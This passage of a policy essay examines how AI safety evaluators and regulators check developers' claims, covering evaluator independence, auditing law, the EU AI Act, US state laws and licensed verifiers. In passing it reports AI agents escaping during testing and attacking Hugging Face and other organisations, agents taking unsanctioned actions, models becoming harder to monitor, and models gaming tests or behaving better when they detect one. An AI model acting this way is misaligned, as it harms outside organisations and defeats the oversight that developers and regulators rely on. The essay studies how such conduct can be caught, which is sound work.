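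Evaluators would benefit from some of these demands, such as secure funding and better access. That doesn't make the demands unreasonable, and many signatories don't work for evaluators. The conditions have a more serious gap, which is that they protect evaluators from companies but do little to protect readers from poor evaluations. They require technical expertise but don't specify who should check it or what an evaluator owes to people who rely on a careless report.

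The letter describes AEF-1, the standard that Transluce is using at OpenAI, as a step towards fixed terms. METR helped write AEF-1, according to its *Careers* page. The signatories cite the Frontier Risk Report as an early use of the standard. It makes sense for experienced evaluators to draft such a standard, but they are then writing rules for their own work.

*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that standards written by industry lack credibility. It distinguishes standards for AI systems, which cover what a system must do, from standards for audits, which cover how to examine it. It proposes a permanent board to maintain the audit standards, as in accounting. Fixed rules would soon go out of date because new models and tools create new risks, so the board would keep revising them with help from developers, auditors, governments and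 the public. Companies could still gain influence over the board, and the paper acknowledges that this has happened with standards in other industries.

### Who pays the evaluator

Apollo Research and METR disagree about whether an evaluator should take money from the companies it evaluates. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (Apollo Research, 2025) states that Apollo generally asks for a fair market price. It does not accept fees that depend on the outcome, or separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Apollo also excludes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company.

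Apollo wants evaluation to become a mature industry in which evaluators get fair pay for their work. The main alternative is donations, which a proposal published by Tech Policy Press describes as unpredictable and too small to support enough evaluators. A company that pays for an evaluation may also take it more seriously, although it may equally feel entitled to a helpful report.

Under a fixed fee, an evaluator can't earn more on the current job by pleasing the client, but it may still want to please the client to be hired again. Suppose a yearly contract is worth $1 million to an evaluator, and a harsh report would reduce the chance of renewal from 90% to 50%. The report would then cost the evaluator an expected $400,000 in the following year alone. In Gujarat, auditors filed far fewer false reports after new rules removed this incentive and added rechecks.

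METR accepts no payment from AI companies and no donations from their employees. Most of its income comes from other donations, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has explained that it must compete with AI companies for staff, which is expensive. METR has been able to raise the money. Its *Updates* for August 2026 reports commitments of about $71 million in six months.

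But METR uses large amounts of free computing from the companies and needs their permission to study internal models. If a company withdrew the free computing, METR's donors could pay for access to its public models, but they could not buy access to a model that the company keeps to itself. METR's account of the Frontier Risk Report suggests that this dependence can affect an evaluator's decisions even without payment.

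The proposal in Tech Policy Press would have AI companies pay into a common fund, with the first money coming through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association. No company could then punish a critical evaluator by refusing to pay it. But if the companies jointly chose who received the money, they could still favour lenient evaluators. In Gujarat, factories lost control over both the choice of auditor and the payment, and an AI fund would probably need to take both out of the companies' control too.

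An auditor's other business with a company can create a larger conflict of interest than the evaluation fee. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts, and in 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit.

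An evaluator can have a similar conflict if it also sells safety tools. Apollo Research, which became a public benefit corporation in January 2026, develops software for monitoring AI agents. Building this software may make its staff better at judging a developer's monitoring, and sales could make Apollo less dependent on any one evaluation contract. But AI developers are natural customers for the software, and if one bought it, Apollo would find it harder to judge that developer's monitoring impartially because it would be judging its own product.

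Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. One evaluator it has chosen is Accenture, a consulting firm that partnered with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. Accenture is so large that it hardly depends on Anthropic, and it has far more staff than a small nonprofit. But the partnership looks like the "other significant commercial business" that the Evaluator Forum's conditions rule out.

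### Friends, colleagues and shared beliefs

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives see existing evaluators as too close to the leading companies. Critics have also singled out people at METR for ties to effective altruism, it reports. Members of that movement try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and many of them regard AI as a serious threat to humanity.

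One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee also recently moved to METR. AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the research community has always been small and that people from the companies are well suited to evaluating models.

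*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if the accountants' rules applied. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

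US rules for auditors of public companies treat a spouse's seat on the client's board as a conflict. By that standard, the investigator could have finished the Hugging Face work but would probably have to stay out of later evaluations of OpenAI. Excluding one person is much easier than excluding everyone with friends at a developer. In a field this small, the wider ban could leave only evaluators who are independent but know too little to find anything.

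Friendship with developers would tend to make an evaluator too lenient, but the complaint about effective altruism raises the opposite worry, that a strong belief in catastrophic AI risk would tend to make it too alarmed. Funding from a foundation closely associated with effective altruism could reinforce such beliefs. For example, Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) records a grant of $1,535,480 made as part of the foundation's work on risks from advanced AI. An evaluator could have both biases, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

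METR's published work does not fit neatly with accusations of friendship or alarmism, since it has publicly rejected the reasoning in part of Anthropic's February 2026 report and has judged the catastrophic risk from several models to be low. But a few published verdicts cannot rule out a bias in what METR chooses to study or leaves out. Shared beliefs are also a reason to use several evaluators with different views, since people who all worry about rogue AI may overlook more ordinary harms.

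### What accountants promise, and to whom

Accountants use International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000 (ISAE 3000) to report on matters other than past financial results, such as a company's carbon emissions. The standard requires at least three parties: the practitioner who does the work, the party responsible for the matter under examination, and the intended users, whom the practitioner expects to use the report. The responsible party may be one of the users but not the only one. METR's private reports to the four companies would therefore not count as assurance if nobody else was meant to use them.

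The practitioner also needs suitable criteria for judging the claim, and the intended users must be able to see them. Without criteria, two careful practitioners could examine the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions because they were answering different questions. Cotra thinks much of AI safety still lacks such criteria, since companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to clearly verify or disprove. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to focus on producing new evidence.

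ISAE 3000 offers two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then gives a positive opinion, such as that a company's emissions figures comply with the criteria in all important respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and usually reports only that nothing came to its attention to suggest that the figures are wrong. The practitioner must warn readers in the report that limited assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

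The standard sets no percentages, but the earlier example of 942 reassuring statements, 60 of them false, shows why the difference matters. If the work for limited assurance caught half of the false statements, 30 would remain among the 912 that passed, or 3.3%. If the work for reasonable assurance caught 95%, three would remain among 885, or 0.3%. In this example, a reader who mistook limited for reasonable assurance would underestimate the chance of error about tenfold.

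AI evaluators' wording gives few clues to how much assurance they are offering. METR's judgement that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold sounds like a positive opinion. But METR depended so much on OpenAI's own figures that an accountant in its position could have given at most limited assurance. The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed would warn readers of such limits if evaluators adopted them.

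### Who can sue a careless auditor

Courts have had to decide whether people who never hired an auditor can claim compensation when the auditor's mistake costs them money. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), the accounting firm Touche had certified a balance sheet that put the net worth of Fred Stern & Company, a rubber importer, at more than $1 million, but the company was insolvent. Touche supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders, though it did not know that Ultramares would be one of them. Ultramares lent Stern money and lost it.

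New York's highest court held that Ultramares could not recover for carelessness alone, though it could pursue a claim for fraud. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that a single mistake might otherwise expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". An auditor charges one client a fee based on the work, but cannot know how many other people will rely on the report or how much money they will risk by doing so.

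Many American courts follow a less strict rule from section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law. Under this rule, a careless auditor can be liable to a limited group of people whom it intends to guide, or knows its client intends to guide, in a particular transaction or a very similar one. If Touche had known that Stern wanted the balance sheet to get a loan from Ultramares, Ultramares would have had a good claim. An auditor is not liable merely because it could foresee that lenders might read its report.

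In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), Britain's House of Lords held that the auditors of Fidelity, an electronics company, owed no duty to Caparo as an investor, even if they had been careless. Caparo had bought shares in Fidelity and then taken it over. It said it had relied on audited accounts that showed a profit of £1.3 million when Fidelity had really lost more than £400,000. The Lords reasoned that the law required the audit so that shareholders as a group could supervise the directors, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares.

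The reasoning in *Caparo* is useful even to readers who never intend to sue. Suppose a hospital group reads METR's evaluation of Sol and decides to let the model maintain its computer network. METR tested whether Sol could automate AI research or help cause a catastrophe. A model far from able to do either could still delete patient records. The hospital group would be using the evaluation for a purpose it wasn't meant to serve, however well METR had done its work.

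If METR had been careless and the hospital lost money, a court would probably reject the hospital's claim under all three rules. METR did not know about the hospital or its decision, and it had told the public not to treat the evaluation as accountability. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), a warning of this kind protected a bank that had given a careless credit reference "without responsibility". The House of Lords held that people can owe a duty of care for what they say, but that the bank owed none because of its disclaimer. Later British law restricts unreasonable disclaimers by businesses.

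Physical injury could change the result. Section 311 of the *Restatement* covers physical harm caused by careless information, including harm to people who never saw the information but whom the speaker should have expected it to endanger. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court let a woman who had slipped in a pair of new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. The court stressed that the publisher endorsed products for its own financial gain, so a nonprofit that accepts no fee could argue that its case is different. It is uncertain how a court would treat an AI evaluator.

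### What a public AI evaluation still lacks

METR's two publications meet some of the accountants' requirements, but their readers have much less protection than the intended users of an assurance report.

| What a reader would need | GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation | Frontier Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Named users | None | Industry, civil society, academia and government |
| Criteria for the conclusion | Partly OpenAI's Critical threshold | METR's own questions and definitions |
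| Level of assurance in the accountants' sense | None | None |
| Evaluator's control over the text | OpenAI could block conclusions based on non-public information | Companies could leave early or redact, but could not block the report |
| Answerability to readers | METR warned the public not to rely on it for this | METR said it had not designed the pilot for robust accountability |

The list of users for the Frontier Risk Report comes from Neal & Leroy and includes almost anyone who might read it. This resembles what Cardozo called an "indeterminate class". An evaluator could instead name narrower groups and the decisions it means to inform, such as a company's board deciding whether to keep using an agent internally. Others could still read the report, but they would know that the evaluator had not written it for their decisions.

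Making evaluators liable to everyone would not work well. The faulty CrowdStrike update caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in Britain, about 28 times the $71 million in commitments that METR raised in six months. A judgement of that size would bankrupt METR and compensate the victims for only a small part of their losses. The risk of a lawsuit might also drive away careful evaluators or make them fill their reports with disclaimers. Liability for evaluators could also shift attention from the developer, which built the model and can do far more to prevent the harm.

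After Enron, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies and punish poor work. A similar body could also hold AI evaluators accountable by withdrawing the licences of careless ones. At present, an evaluator that makes a serious mistake mainly risks its reputation. That risk has some effect, since METR publicly corrected its curve-fitting error, but only when someone discovers the mistake.

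Liability could also be limited to particular users and a fixed sum. An insurer that wanted to rely on an evaluation before covering a developer could pay for the extra checking and ask the evaluator to accept liability for careless work up to, say, $10 million. Section 552 has a wider rule for people with a public duty to provide information, who can be liable to anyone the duty is meant to protect. METR has no such duty now. If a law required evaluations to protect power grid operators, those operators might be able to claim against a careless evaluator. The evaluator would then need insurance, and its insurer would want to know what counts as a careful evaluation.

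## What regulators must see for themselves

Most people who receive a safety claim can check it only as far as the developer allows. A customer can read the system card, and an evaluator such as METR or Apollo Research can see what its agreement with the developer covers. A regulator with enough legal power, however, can demand the evidence, fine a company that withholds it or lies, and take the model off the market.

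A developer may have good reasons not to publish a way around its safeguards or the details of an algorithm, but it has much less reason to withhold them from a regulator who is legally bound to keep them confidential. A regulator who questions several companies can also notice when one has found a problem that the others say they don't have.

A regulator decides for people who cannot check a developer's safety evaluation, so it needs stronger evidence than a customer does. Even someone who never uses AI can lose access to their bank or hospital in an AI-enabled cyberattack.

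### Inspecting, delegating and punishing

Officials who inspect the evidence themselves do not depend on anyone the developer has chosen or paid. They can get records that no private evaluator could force a company to produce, and they learn how evaluations go wrong, which helps them ask better questions next time. But they need scarce specialists, and inspecting every model thoroughly could delay useful products. An agency that has approved a model may also be slow to admit a mistake.

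A regulator could instead approve private verifiers to do the work. Verifiers can usually pay specialists more than a government can, and several of them can try different methods. But the regulator then has to decide whether to believe the verifiers, which brings back the problems of access, payment and independence. Pollution auditors in Gujarat gave the state very little useful information until new rules changed who chose and paid them and required engineers to recheck their readings. A regulator that delegates therefore still needs enough expertise to repeat part of the work.

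The cheapest option is to accept developers' statements and punish false ones. It makes sense to make developers responsible for getting things right, since they know most about their own models. But the expected fine may be too small to deter a false statement. Suppose a company with annual revenue of €20 billion faces a fine of 3%, or €600 million, and has a 10% chance of being caught. The expected fine is €60 million, about one day's revenue. If a false statement let the company release a major model a month early, it could easily gain more than that. Fines also do little about honest mistakes, and after a catastrophe the company might be unable to pay.

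These options depend on one another. A fine deters lying only if someone is likely to discover the lie, which usually requires an inspection.

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. Providers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026.

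Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand the documents a company must keep and any other information it needs to judge compliance. Each request must state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains fully responsible for what they write. METR put similar questions to OpenAI in 2025, but if it had doubted the answers, it could have done little beyond reporting its doubts.

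If the information is insufficient, the Commission can run its own evaluation of the model under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts. It can appoint outside experts to do this and demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission should therefore be able to examine more than the version of a model that customers get.

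Article 93 of the *EU AI Act* lets the Commission require a company to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

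None of these three articles mentions entering a company's offices or interviewing its staff. The Commission can test whether a model has a dangerous ability. But if a company denies that its managers ignored a warning, officials may have only its written answers and the documents they know to ask for. METR found errors in Anthropic's account of its training by asking follow-up questions. Officials can do that too, but METR could also talk to employees privately.

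The Code of Practice gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to send the AI Office a full report on each of their most powerful models, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. The public may get only a summary of this report. Signatories also agree to use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

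Christoph notes that the Commission has promised to trust signatories more and to send other companies more requests for information. This gives companies a reason to sign, but a regulator learns more from whether a company has kept its promises than from whether it made them. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose models hacked other organisations during testing in 2026, both signed.

### How the Commission has used its powers

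The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of the most powerful models received extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, wanted to know how much access developers give outside evaluators and how they handle outside safety recommendations. Developers had previously been able to keep most of these details private.

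Virkkunen said the request did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. Informal talks can be quicker and franker, but a company has a legal duty to answer a formal request. If it does not, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) reports that the Commission had written to more than 30 companies by September 1, mostly about safety and copyright. Ten days later, a Commission spokesman publicly mentioned the possibility of a recall. According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), this was the first time the Commission had done so in connection with specific incidents.

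OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the Commission documents after the summer's incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) says that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Office later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says that the Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

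In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information". The Commission had not announced any evaluation of either company's models under Article 92, so as far as the public knew, it was still relying on what the companies wrote.

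Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, and both companies' models escaped during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the exemption applies, the Commission might be able to examine a model only once a company offers it in Europe. That would be too late to prevent an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in a model's development.

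Uuk also describes an open letter from three policy organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. Article 92 already provides much of the legal power for this, but using it requires people to carry out the checks.

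### What California and New York receive

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies mainly on publication. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (reproduced by Public.Law) contains its chief duties. A large developer must publish a safety framework and, for each new model, summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. The developer must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but the section does not require it to hire any.

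California receives some information that the public does not. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. Developers also report serious incidents to the office. From 2027 the office will publish annual reports that combine and anonymise these incidents, according to DLA Piper (2025). Readers of these reports may therefore not learn which company had an incident, although officials will know.

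A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. Investigators who later suspect a redaction was misleading could then compare the published version with the full one.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines this risk as covering events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A false claim that a model never deletes a customer's files would normally fall outside the ban, though ordinary consumer law might cover it. For large developers, the ban also covers false statements about whether they follow their own frameworks.

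A statement does not break the rule if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so an honest claim that a model can't hack could still be unlawful if no competent team would have relied on the test behind it. A court would have to decide what counts as reasonable testing in a field with few settled standards.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. The final law allows up to $1 million per violation. Legislators reduced that maximum from an earlier $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. If the state had an even chance of proving a particular lie, the expected penalty would be at most $500,000. Penalties for repeated false statements could add up to more, and damage to a company's reputation might cost it far more than the fine.

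A ban on false statements could also lead cautious lawyers to advise developers to say as little as possible. SB 53 limits this by requiring certain disclosures, but a developer can meet those requirements with short summaries. It might not volunteer an uncertain early warning that would have helped outsiders.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, regulators will mostly see what developers choose to write until something goes wrong.

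In September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In November he sued the company. The department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

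The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but for several weeks ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The attack itself lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it.

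No court has decided whether these allegations are true. If they are, the most useful evidence was in OpenAI's monitoring records before the attack, when nobody in California's government was looking at them. The subpoena can help establish who was responsible, and the lawsuit may make other companies more careful about what they promise, but neither could have stopped the agents in July.

### Access by invitation in Washington and London

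The US federal government seeks early access to AI models but does not generally require it by law. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine their best models up to 30 days before release. Officials could then test a model while its developer still has time to change it. Neither California nor New York requires developers to allow such testing before release.

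The framework may be less voluntary than it sounds. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, then allowed them back on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis in Lawfare, describes the result as licensing in practice. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

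Officials have good reasons to keep some tests secret, such as those that reveal how to build a weapon. But the public can't tell which models the officials tested, what they looked for or what would have led them to object. Someone who hears that a model has been through government testing has to trust both the developer and the officials, with almost no basis for judging either.

Britain's AI Security Institute has some of the most experienced government testers, but it has no legal power to demand a model or block its release, so it could not continue testing a company's models if the company stopped inviting it in. It did not get to test the final safeguards of GPT-5.5 properly. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents across ten of its evaluation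 runs, which testers could not have observed by only reading companies' summaries.

| Arrangement | What officials receive | Whether officials can inspect for themselves | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Documents, model reports and answers to formal requests | Yes, including the model and its source code | Summaries from the developer and announcements by the Commission |
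| California's SB 53 | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Not routinely, but the attorney general can issue subpoenas in an investigation | Safety frameworks and summaries of assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Incident reports | Not routinely | Safety frameworks and information about new models |
| US voluntary framework | Early access to leading models | Yes, when the developer takes part | Very little |
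| UK AI Security Institute | Models and information that companies agree to share | Yes, within the agreement | The findings the institute publishes |

### How rarely laws require an independent check

Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions that have influence over AI but no company building the most capable models. These include the EU but not the United States or China. Of 136 provisions, 90 (about two-thirds) leave the assessment to the party whose work is being assessed, and 30 allow an independent third party to do it.

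Many of the provisions in the survey are also only advice, and just 22% are in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. Almost all the public bodies that evaluate AI, including Britain's, lack the power to act on what they find. The survey counts a sentence in a national strategy the same as an article of the AI Act, so the count is a better measure of how common such rules are than of how much they achieve.

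Smaller countries may reasonably decide that they cannot inspect a company they neither license nor tax. Schwab and colleagues discuss Anton Leicht's view that such countries should concentrate on how people use AI within their borders. A country could, for example, require hospitals to test a model before using it. But hospitals would seldom have the developer's training records, and the country would still depend on an American or European regulator to examine them.

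That regulator's assurance would be more useful to other governments if it came with some of the evidence. Otherwise the European Commission could pass a developer's claim on to a dozen health ministries that would be unable to question it.

### How drug regulators check a company's evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a more demanding model. A company has to show the agency that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. The company submits data on individual patients as well as its own conclusions, so the agency's statisticians can rerun the analysis and notice if the company left out patients who did badly or chose the one statistical method that produced a good result.

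Reanalysis can't show whether the patients existed, so the FDA also inspects hospitals and clinics that take part in trials. In a safety study of about 24,000 people taking the antibiotic Ketek, inspectors visited the doctor who had enrolled the most patients and found signs of fraud. The doctor later went to prison. A statistician with only the spreadsheet might have missed the fraud, because invented patients can produce tidy data.

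The FDA still approved Ketek in 2004, relying partly on safety reports from other countries. Cases of severe liver damage followed, and in 2007 the agency withdrew approval for two of the drug's three uses. Inspectors had found the fraud, but the agency had to decide what to do about the missing evidence. A federal inspector general also estimated in 2007 that the agency had inspected only about 1% of trial sites over six years.

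An AI regulator could copy much of this. It could get every test attempt instead of an average score, rerun the scoring under several rules, and visit the developer to compare the results with the original logs. For GPT-5.6 Sol, rescoring would have shown how much the time horizon depended on how cheating was treated. A visit could also reveal test runs that the company had left out.

But approving AI models at the point of sale, as regulators do with drugs, would miss some of the most important risks. A drug company can measure harm in volunteers, while an AI company can't let a model attack a power grid to see whether it succeeds. A model may also behave better when it detects a test, which isn't a problem with drugs. An approved drug stays chemically the same, but a developer can change a model's safeguards or tools overnight. And unlike an unapproved drug in storage, a model can do harm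 before release, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked another company.

### How aviation regulators lost sight of the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers do certification work on its behalf. Boeing staff did much of this work for the 737 MAX. They knew the aircraft well, but their employer wanted approval on time. In a 2016 Boeing survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39% of respondents in this role reported undue pressure.

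The MAX had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down if a single sensor indicated that it was climbing too steeply. In an early safety analysis, the software could move the horizontal part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. After test flights, Boeing increased this to 2.5 degrees and allowed the software to act at lower speeds, but important FAA officials did not learn of the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two aircraft, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

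In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the 737 MAX's flight-control software. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines. Lying to the regulator was already illegal, but neither the law nor the risk of a large penalty prevented the deception. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

Delegation failed here mainly because the FAA no longer knew enough to take the work back. A modest feature had become critical, and the officials who might have asked for a new analysis depended on Boeing to tell them about the change. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by treating a new model version as a minor update because the developer called it one. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf and required manufacturers to disclose more about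 critical systems.

The comparison with Boeing makes delegation look worse than it would have to be for AI, because Boeing's certifiers worked for Boeing, while most current proposals would use separate organisations. In other ways, AI oversight is harder to delegate. The FAA had decades of detailed rules for its delegates to apply, and crash investigators could recover the wreckage and work out what had failed. AI verifiers have few agreed standards, and if a model slightly weakens a company's security, nobody may ever trace the damage back to the model.

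### Licensed verifiers

An independent verification organisation (IVO) would be a private body that a government licenses to judge whether an AI system meets set requirements. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a rapidly growing collection of laws on IVOs.

California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations apply for official IVO status, but it does not require developers to use them. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an annual audit of catastrophic risk by competent auditors who are financially independent of them, but its law names no authority to decide which auditors qualify. A developer there could therefore choose a friendly but inexperienced firm.

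Connecticut's pilot programme will approve up to five verifiers. A company that passes verification can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues it. This gives companies a good reason to volunteer, but it also makes a lenient verifier more valuable to them. If a company can choose its verifier, Connecticut will need to recheck some of the results.

In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require the largest developers to have a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department assess them every six months. A separate discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect verifiers from lawsuits unless they committed wilful misconduct. This would make it easier for small organisations to become verifiers. But someone harmed by a careless verifier could not sue it, so the government would need to be willing to revoke its licence.

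Kalkar and colleagues want verifiers to record their questions and methods before testing begins, so that they cannot later drop an awkward test without explanation. An oversight body would check whether the verifiers' requests for access were proportionate, and an arbitrator would settle disputes with companies. If a company still withheld evidence, the verifier could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Under such rules, OpenAI alone could not have settled its dispute with Apollo over the scope of the assessment.

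The oversight body would receive the full report, including confidential evidence, while the public would get a statement of the result and its limits. Kalkar and colleagues quote other researchers who say that a verifier shown only what a developer selects would be "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". An oversight body that received the full report could end up doing the same if nobody there could understand it.

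Most of these laws concentrate on catastrophic risk. Kalkar and colleagues think verifiers should also serve the hospitals, employers and public agencies that use AI, since a model's maker cannot anticipate everything that could go wrong in their work. They cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside company for data about its computer system and could not give the state's auditor general credible and complete information in time. Power over an organisation that uses AI is therefore not enough when its supplier holds the evidence.

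Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations in this field that would probably benefit if governments required more independent evaluation. Their wider remit would also need many more specialists than exist now. Without them, a regulator may have to choose between checking one advanced model well and hundreds of ordinary uses badly.

### Plans from the companies

Some AI companies and their leaders have proposed ways to oversee their own industry. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants a standards body for AI. Common standards would help in Illinois, where the most basic problem is that nobody has decided what a competent audit involves. But a standards body that only wrote rules would not know whether companies followed them. To find out, it would need access to the companies' evidence, or a regulator that had such access. It would also need money that the companies could not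 threaten to withdraw.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block dangerous training. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Because officials could act during development, they could intervene closer to the point at which the Hugging Face attack arose than under the other plans discussed here.

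David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company would use regulation for its own benefit. Expensive rules can protect large companies from new competitors. Lawmakers can reduce this danger by exempting small developers, as SB 53 does for many of its duties. It would be harder to prevent Anthropic from having too much influence over what evaluators look for, because its staff know far more about the subject than most legislators do.

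In October, Politico published a weaker draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), in The Next Web, reports that evaluators would not have needed a licence and that the government could have blocked a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the catastrophic risk had to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

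The word "imminent" would have made this power very hard to use. Suppose evaluators thought a model had a 2% chance of causing $100 billion in damage over the next year. The expected loss would be $2 billion, but few judges would call such an event imminent. METR's finding that Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold would not have been enough either. Under this bill, the government would have had to prove that a model was dangerous, often with evidence only the developer could supply, whereas a drug company has to show that its own product is safe.

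Anthropic could reply that a government able to block models on weaker grounds might do so for political reasons. The sudden withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June shows that this concern is real. A better compromise might let officials briefly delay a release while they examine the evidence, but require stronger proof for a longer ban. The developer would then have a reason to hand over its records quickly.

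### Where scarce inspectors should look

Before the AI Office gained its full powers, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Apollo's planned assessment at OpenAI could take about two person-years. At that rate, 40 people could complete 20 such assessments a year if they did nothing else. But they also have to read companies' reports, investigate incidents and prepare legal cases. Christoph cites a recommendation that the EU employ at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, but that date may be too late for models that companies are building now.

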